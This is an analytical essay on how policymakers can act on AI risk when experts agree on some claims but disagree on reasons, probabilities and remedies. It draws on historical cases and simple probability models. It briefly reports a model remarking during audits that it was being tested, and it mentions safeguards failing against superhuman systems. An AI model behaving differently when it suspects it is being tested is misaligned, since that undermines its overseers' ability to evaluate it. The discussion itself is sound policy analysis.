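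They would disagree even more about what should follow from an audit. Suppose the auditor reports that a new model behaved well in every test but often remarked that it was being tested, as Claude 4.6 did. Someone who fears loss of control may want the company to keep the model in isolation. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology may want a gradual release with close monitoring. Someone worried about unfair hiring would learn almost nothing from the finding. If a law requires an audit but doesn't specify what should follow, the decision is left to the company, which has money at stake.

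Auditors who can see how much computing power a company uses, and for what, could also verify an international slowdown. Gao would see that as an advantage, but a sceptic who supported audits only to check product claims might then oppose them.

### When circumstances change

Those sceptics illustrate the first of Stix and Maas's limits. People who agree only on a policy have to negotiate again when the situation changes, because they have no shared reason from which to work out what to do. For example, the statement that Gao and Moore both signed doesn't cover what to do if automated research suddenly tripled the pace of progress. Given their reasons, Gao would favour slowing down at once, while Moore would first want to find out whether China was slowing down too.

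The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Stix and Maas cite as a success, ended in much the same way. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union collapsed and American leaders came to worry more about missiles from smaller states. The treaty had lasted thirty years, a long time for a stopgap, but a similar agreement on AI may not last as long because AI has changed a great deal in three years.

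Sunstein replies that a complete theory can also become outdated. If judges settled every question of principle today, they would bind their successors to today's understanding of facts and values, while a narrow ruling lets later judges use what they have learned. But he accepts that narrow agreement is sometimes not enough, because when decisions in similar cases conflict, judges need a more general principle to explain or correct them.

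The first part of this reply works well for AI, where a detailed theory from 2021 would already need heavy revision. The second assumes people will have time to find the more general principle. Courts can usually wait for the next case, but a government facing a dangerous model might have only days. The camps could reduce the problem by writing down some conditions in advance, such as which audit results require a delay and when the law expires. They would have to argue about those conditions now, while delay does little harm, and some of the agreement would probably disappear.

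### Why cheap measures win

A measure that imposes almost no burden is easy to support for any reason. As the burden grows, people who think the danger is small are the first to stop supporting it. Agreement between the camps therefore tends to produce modest policies, whatever the size of the danger.

Recent law in California is an example. SB 1047, which would have required independent audits, failed. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits, which are a greater burden on companies than publishing a plan.

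Sunstein values small steps because they let people with different convictions show one another respect. A court that rules narrowly does not tell the losing side that its deepest beliefs are wrong, so the loser has less to resent and more reason to accept the next decision. This is a good argument in a society whose members must live together long after each dispute. It is less persuasive to someone who expects a permanent catastrophe and so cares more about whether the measure works than whether the other side feels respected.

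Experts who worry about catastrophe still have a reason to accept a modest measure if it does not replace a more demanding one. Disclosure rules may reveal information that makes it easier to pass audit requirements later. But they may also let politicians say that they have dealt with AI and move on. California's SB 53 is too recent to show whether it will lead to anything stronger.

Sunstein does not claim that agreement makes a policy right. People can agree on an unjust or useless measure for different bad reasons. Support from people with different reasons shows that a law can pass and may last, but not whether the audits would find anything. The experts' shared doubts about evaluation are more relevant to that question than their shared support for audits.

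### The radiation panel of 1956

The most serious problem is that a joint recommendation can hide disagreement. In the mid-1950s, as nuclear tests spread fallout around the world, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists to advise on radiation. In 1956 the panel recommended that, on average, people's reproductive organs receive no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from artificial sources by the age of 30. The geneticists agreed on this limit even though their estimates of the damage from radiation differed widely.

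In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher and historian John Beatty studied how the panel reached its position. The members had to decide a difficult and politically important scientific question, and concerns about their credibility and authority shaped the negotiations. Their report gave the public a jointly accepted position and masked how much they disagreed.

*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes two of Beatty's suggestions for why experts might do this. One is that experts may paternalistically think it good for the public to hear a single voice, as parents may hide their quarrels from their children. The other is that experts who openly contest one another's claims risk losing their status as experts.

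The report's authorship is also disputed. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I Genetics Panel* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) cites letters from four panellists as evidence that a third party wrote the public version. Calabrese has long attacked the scientific model behind the panel's advice, and these charges of misconduct are contested. Beatty's point does not depend on them, because honest experts can also hide a disagreement when they agree to speak with one voice.

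The hidden disagreement mattered because people wanted to use the report for more than the limit. A government deciding whether to continue nuclear tests needs some idea of how many children the fallout will harm. The geneticists agreed on a limit but gave very different estimates of that number, so the limit was a poor substitute for the estimates. Similarly, a minister who learns that all her advisers support AI audits has little help in deciding whether to let a company train a much more powerful model.

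Sunstein's defence of silence does not extend this far. He argues that people who leave their deepest reasons unsaid save time and avoid needless conflict, which is true of the three judges and the march. But judges' disagreements about free speech are well known, and a judge who supports the result for a different reason can put that reason on record in a concurring opinion. Lawyers read these opinions to predict how the court may split in a later case.

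The geneticists could likewise have recommended the limit together, printed each member's estimate, and said which of them would want a stricter limit if people's exposure rose. The joint essay in Asterisk comes close to this, because it includes one team's or the other's reservations about most of the shared claims. *Pacing the Frontier* does it less systematically, by letting signatories publish comments beside the statement. Readers can learn from these comments that Gao wants a slowdown and that Sawyer is afraid of a bad one.

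## Whether partial agreement justifies deference on policy

Ministers and legislators seldom have the training to judge whether alignment is unsolved or why an evaluation is unreliable. They can defer to experts, which means adopting the experts' view without assessing the reasons for it. But a good reason to defer to experts on a claim about the world may not be a reason to defer to them on what to do about it.

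An engineer might tell a town council that an old bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing within ten years. The council would be foolish to argue about the 5%. But the decision to close, repair or replace the bridge also depends on the town's budget, the length of the detour, and how much danger people will accept for a shorter drive to work. The engineer may know no more about these than the council.

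Suppose a minister accepts that nobody knows how to align superhuman AI, and her advisers suggest that she require a licence to train any very large model. Before she can act, she also needs to know:

- whether licences would reduce the danger, or whether companies would move abroad or train smaller models that are just as capable;
- what licences would cost, including the benefits of AI that would arrive later;
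- what side effects they would have, such as protecting the largest companies from competitors;
- how to weigh safety against freedom, and harm to people alive today against harm to future generations.

None of the four widely shared claims about AI answers these questions. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, most of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research a severe and urgent risk. But they disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why particular remedies might be worse than the problem.

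### Which experts to believe

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use without mastering the subject:

1. how well each expert answers the other's arguments;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials;
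4. whether either has an interest or bias that could distort their judgment;
5. how often each has been right before.

The two camps in AI differ little in their credentials. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but they disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Neither side ran out of replies in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, and each could list the other's best arguments.

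Counting experts looks more promising for claims that both camps accept, but Goldman shows how it can mislead. A guru may have a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, and their agreement adds nothing to his word. In Bayesian terms, when a second expert agrees with a first, the odds that the claim is true should rise by the factor

P(second accepts it, if the first accepts it and it is true) / P(second accepts it, if the first accepts it and it is false)

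Suppose the minister starts with even odds, and an expert who accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones endorses the claim. She should now think it 80% likely to be true. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, the chance rises to 94%. If the second expert simply follows the first, the chance stays at 80%, because a follower would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. A partly independent colleague can still add evidence. One who looks for flaws in the first expert's reasoning, and so agrees 90% of the time when the first expert is right but only 45% when the first is wrong, raises the chance to 89%.

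*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports extreme agreement among language models, but this probably adds little. Models from many developers answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or similar disempowerment, and the middle 90% of them gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers surveyed in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so a minister who consulted 200 of them would learn hardly more than if she had consulted one.

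Narayanan and Kapoor, like the *AI 2027* team, have a strong motive to look for flaws in the other side's claims, as a critical colleague would.

Goldman illustrates bias with a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Employees of AI companies may profit when people believe their company's products are powerful, and safety researchers may raise money more easily when people believe AI is dangerous. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as a company researcher's admission that nobody can yet align superhuman systems, deserve more trust.

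Goldman warns that outsiders have the most trouble detecting a bias when a whole field shares it. Almost everyone who works on AI, in either camp, benefits from the belief that AI is important and advancing quickly. Agreement about rapid progress would therefore be suspect if it were the only evidence, but outsiders can also try the systems themselves.

Goldman thinks past success may be a layperson's best guide to which experts to trust. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. Similarly, a minister can compare old forecasts of AI capabilities with what AI systems now do, though she cannot check forecasts of extinction this way. Both groups in the 2023 study seem to have greatly underestimated how much AI would progress in mathematics by 2030.

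These tests support more deference on some claims than on others. The minister has good grounds to accept that capabilities are advancing, because she can check it. She also has fairly good grounds to accept that nobody has a proven method for aligning superhuman systems, because a company that had one would be eager to announce it. She has much weaker grounds for accepting any expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because no expert has a record of forecasting such events.

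Applying the tests also takes some expertise. An outsider can't easily tell whether two researchers reached the same view independently, or whether one of them has answered an objection or only sounded confident. A minister who relies on Goldman's list should expect to spot the worst advisers more reliably than the best.

### What science can settle

Even trustworthy experts can settle a policy only in some circumstances. In *Values* (Pielke, 2012), a chapter of *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke compares two decisions. In the first, people in an auditorium hear that a tornado may be approaching and must decide whether to stay or go down to the basement. They all want to survive, so once they learn where the tornado is heading, they know what to do. In the second, the same people must decide whether to allow abortion. They disagree mainly about values, so learning more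 biology would not bring them to agreement.

Adler, who reviewed Pielke's work in The New Atlantis, writes that science can identify the best policy only in rare cases, when there are few options and people broadly share the underlying values. Deciding what to do about an approaching tornado is also easy because people give up almost nothing by going to the basement.

Like the people in the auditorium, both AI camps want to survive, but they have many options, and some of these would require large sacrifices. Some people would also lose more than others. A patient waiting for a new drug and a healthy person who fears extinction could believe the same forecast and still want different policies.

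*Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes four roles that Pielke distinguishes for scientists. A pure scientist prefers not to give advice, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker clarifies the available options. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke adds the stealth issue advocate, who disguises advocacy as science.

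Pielke has no objection to an AI researcher who advocates openly, for example by signing a letter that calls for a pause. He objects to stealth advocacy, which presents a choice about tradeoffs and values as a scientific finding. A researcher who tells a minister that "the science requires a pause" because alignment is unsolved is doing this, and so is one who says that science rules out regulation because nobody has proved that AI could cause extinction.

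Pielke thinks a government may not need an honest broker when advocacy groups together cover the available choices. AI campaigners cover a wide range, from a ban on superintelligence to no new rules, but those who favor one option have little reason to describe its drawbacks. Ministers might therefore learn more from a document in which both camps estimate the effects of the same ten policies than from another joint recommendation. Choosing the ten would also involve judgment, so somebody outside both camps should be able to add to the list.

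### How likely is likely enough

People who give very different probabilities can still support the same policy if it is cheap enough. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. A policy costs *C* and reduces the probability by a fraction *r*. Without the policy, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss plus the cost is (1 − *r*)*pL* + *C*. The policy is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller, which is the case when

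*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which the policy is worth its cost. The table applies it to three policies that would each cut the risk by 10%. The two probabilities are the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study.

| Cost as a share of the loss (*C*/*L*) | Action threshold | Someone who says 0.12% | Someone who says 20% |
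|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | Supports it | Supports it |
| 0.001 | 1% | Opposes it | Supports it |
| 0.03 | 30% | Opposes it | Opposes it |

If a catastrophe cost as much as ten years of the world's output, the cheapest of these policies would cost about nine hours of output and the next one less than four days. Both groups should accept the cheapest, although their estimates differ by a factor of 167. But the sceptics pass the threshold only narrowly. Their median at the start of the study was 0.10%, which would have left them indifferent, and some gave lower figures. Most sceptics will support a policy only if it costs much less than the typical sceptic would pay.

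Disagreement about nearer events often divides people over fewer policies. In a pilot study described by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. Superforecasters gave 8%. If a government proposed to prepare for such a jump, the two groups would disagree only about policies that become worthwhile at a probability between 8% and 20%.

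A minister does not have to decide which camp is right. Suppose she gives the concerned group's 20% a weight of *w* and the sceptics' 0.12% the remaining weight. Her own estimate is above 1% if

*w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.12% > 1%

This is true whenever *w* is above about 4.4%, so she should support the policy in the middle row even if she gives the concerned group only a 1-in-20 chance of being right. The weakness of this method is that it gives the most influence to whoever names the highest probability. If someone claims that catastrophe is certain, a weight of just 1% passes the same threshold. She therefore still has to answer Goldman's question about whom to trust, and has to give some claims almost no weight.

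In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They doubt any estimate of *p* and point out that *L* depends on people's moral views. Some people count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which can make the loss practically infinite. The threshold then falls to zero, and any policy that reduces the risk at all seems justified, whatever its drawbacks.

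These are good reasons not to derive a policy from the formula, but it can still help people see where they disagree. A sceptic who opposes a cheap measure must think that the risk is below the threshold, that the measure would not work, or that it costs more than its supporters admit. A minister can ask the sceptic which of these is the objection.

### When a policy might backfire

The table assumed that everybody agrees on how well a policy would work. Estimates of this are rare, but the panel of Saeri and colleagues gave some. With extra efforts to reduce the risks, its average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, so *r* was about 43%. For misalignment, *r* was about 47%. If a catastrophe did only $100 billion of damage, the study's minimum, the nine-point cut for weapons and cyberattacks would be worth $9 billion. But these estimates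 are for cost-effective efforts in general, and a minister has to choose a particular law. Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one important group of policies would increase the danger. By nonproliferation they mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Their argument has four parts:

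- Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher.
- With fewer suppliers, many products would depend on the same model, and one flaw could affect them all. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.
- Only the few licensed companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.
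- Governments that relied on keeping AI out of the wrong hands would neglect other defences, such as controls on the materials for making a virus. A single leaked model could then do great harm.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation. The paper describes nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

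Doubts of this kind can reverse the case for a cheap policy. Suppose someone thinks a licensing law has a 70% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 30% chance of raising it by 20%. The expected value of *r* is then only

0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 20% = 1%

For a law that costs 0.0001 of the loss, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%, which is enough to divide the two groups. If the chance of backfiring is 40%, the expected value of *r* is −2%, and the law is not worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe. People who accept that estimate should oppose the law more firmly the more they fear a catastrophe.

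Side effects matter even if the law reduces the risk. If the harm from less competition were five times the law's direct cost, the total cost would be six times as high and the threshold would be 0.6%. The sceptics' estimates would again be below it and the concerned group's above it.

The concerned side replies that resilience will not work against the systems it fears most. The *AI 2027* team wrote in Asterisk that it expects safeguards other than alignment to fail against superhuman systems. If so, society cannot recover from the first serious failure, and limiting who builds such systems becomes essential. Someone who holds this view can also accept that restrictions are imperfect, because a rule that delayed the spread of a dangerous model by two years might still give researchers time to find a defence.

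Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply, acknowledging that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence and that the open models they prefer could unleash one. Each camp's favoured policy could therefore increase the risk the other camp fears, and a compromise might combine the disadvantages of both.

They propose starting with measures that would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. These include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, whistleblower protections, and stronger democratic institutions such as a free press. They hope people with very different beliefs can agree on these measures. They also recommend promoting competition and open models, but cautiously and while staying ready to change course, because both could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

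Some people who reject their theory accept much of their advice, which is another incompletely theorized agreement. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is not normal, since a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

A policy that would help in every scenario can still be too weak for the one that occurs. An early-warning system, for example, is useful only if somebody can act on the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Both camps therefore have a reason to act early, though they disagree about how much early action would achieve.

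### Combining claims that experts accept

A minister might try to build her case from claims that each have wide support, but fewer experts may accept all of them together. Suppose 80% of experts accept each of three claims: AI will soon be more capable than its overseers, nobody knows how to align such systems, and a licensing law would slow their development. The share who accept all three is 40% if a different 20% reject each claim, about 51% (0.8³) if the answers are unrelated, and 80% if the same 20% reject every claim.

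In general, if a share *a* of experts accepts each of *n* claims, the share that accepts them all could be as low as

1 − *n*(1 − *a*)

If 80% of experts accept each of five claims, it is possible that none of them accept all five, because a different 20% could reject each claim. Separate percentages therefore do not show whether most experts accept the argument that connects the claims. Surveyors would have to report how many experts accepted all five.

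Majority votes can also contradict each other. Suppose three experts agree that a government should delay a new model if and only if its developers could not control it and a delay would make it safer.

| | Developers could not control it | A delay would make it safer | Delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

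Each expert's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another, because two of the three experts accept each premise and two reject the conclusion that follows from both premises.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that better voting rules cannot remove the problem completely. On linked questions like these, no method of combining judgments can do all of the following:

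- accept any consistent set of answers that each expert might give;
- give every expert the same influence;
- treat every question in the same way;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers for the group.

The organisers of a panel usually have to choose between two methods. They can ask the experts to vote on the premises and work out the conclusion from the results, which here means delaying the model, or they can ask only about the conclusion, which means releasing it. Asking about the premises is sensible when different experts know about different premises. A specialist in AI control may be a good judge of whether developers could control the model but a poor judge of what they would do with extra time. Yet two of the three experts oppose a delay, so the minister could not honestly say that most of them recommend it.

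AI Impacts found something similar on a large scale in its December 2024 survey, where 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Yet Portfolio reports that 34% preferred faster AI progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least one in six respondents saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome and still did not want AI progress to slow down.

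Even the 34% who preferred slower progress did not necessarily want a law. Respondents to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. No single country can slow every project equally, so a respondent could prefer slower progress everywhere but oppose a national law for fear that other countries would move ahead.

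Researchers were slightly less supportive of faster progress than in 2023, when 38% wanted faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. These answers predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds, but the answers show that researchers' views of the risk poorly predict the policies they want.

### What a consensus can leave out

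Experts can sometimes agree only by leaving out the outcomes that matter most for a decision. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to estimate it. The IPCC disclosed the omission and said it could not give an upper limit. But anyone who saw only the range could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case, which matters more than the most likely case to an engineer designing a sea wall.

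The IPCC's next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for rapid ice-sheet change and put the upper end of the range at 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century. It also used different scenarios, so the ice estimate does not account for the whole difference.

Agreement about AI has similar gaps. People who agree that a risk is "not negligible" may have different probabilities in mind, and a government that plans only for the lowest of these has in effect sided with the least worried of them. The shared claims in the Asterisk essay leave out the *AI 2027* team's forecast that strong AGI will probably arrive within a decade, because the other team could not accept it.

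A minister should therefore ask for the estimates that a panel could not agree on as well as those it could. She should also ask for the hopeful estimates, since a consensus may leave out benefits that only optimists expect. The worst case is harder to use for AI than for sea-level rise, because physics and the amount of ice on land limit how far the sea can rise. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for AI, so she needs to ask what would have to happen for a proposed disaster to occur and what evidence there is for each step.

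A consensus isn't neutral just because it leaves out disputed estimates. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Pielke has accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis. The same body can be too cautious about the range of possible harm while also being too ready to favour particular policies.

### Whether disagreement shifts the burden of proof

Some people think the lack of agreement is itself a reason not to build superhuman AI. They argue that companies building it would expose everyone to a possible catastrophe, and that anyone who exposes others to a danger owes them good reason to believe it is acceptably small. Companies cannot give that reason until experts agree that such systems would be safe. The Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe is based on this argument.

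One advantage of this argument is that nobody needs to know the value of *p*. It also counters the common mistake of treating disagreement among experts as permission to carry on. A reader commenting on the joint essay in Asterisk thanked both teams for weakening the case of people who argue that a lack of agreement justifies abandoning caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor would place the burden of proof on governments. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's 2024 safety bill did so because the government seemed to be exceeding its legitimate authority for reasons the scholars found unconvincing. This is a serious objection to rules about what people do at their own risk, but it is weaker when the danger falls on others, because people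 who never agreed to bear the risk can also reasonably object.

A demand for agreement can also be impossible to meet. Suppose that a system is safe and that each of 20 experts has a 95% chance of recognising this. The chance that all 20 do is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

A rule requiring unanimity would block the safe system almost two-thirds of the time. Requiring a large majority would avoid much of this problem, but whoever chose the experts could still largely determine the result.

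Developers would also need to know what to prove. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a group whose members, all sceptical from the start, tried to list relevant conditions in a spreadsheet. One condition was that people deeply understand how to make more capable systems serve humanity's good. That is reasonable to want, but no regulator could test for it in that form. A usable rule would have to replace it with requirements an inspector can check, and people who agreed on the general condition could easily disagree about those requirements.

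Delaying AI could also lead to deaths from diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. Experts have no special authority to decide how many such deaths to accept in return for a smaller chance of catastrophe, because that is a question of values. The burden-of-proof argument is most convincing for a few irreversible steps, such as letting AI systems design more capable successors without human checks, and much less convincing for an ordinary chatbot that its developer can withdraw.

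Narayanan and Kapoor compare the fear of catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid warning. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always close to either 0% or 100%, and further observations resolved most of the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger, and they want governments to treat reducing such uncertainty as a goal in its own right. The astronomers could safely wait because the asteroid was years away and nothing they did would bring it closer. But AI developers can create the danger while the research is still under way, so the case for making them prove safety first is strongest for systems they could build before the results are known.
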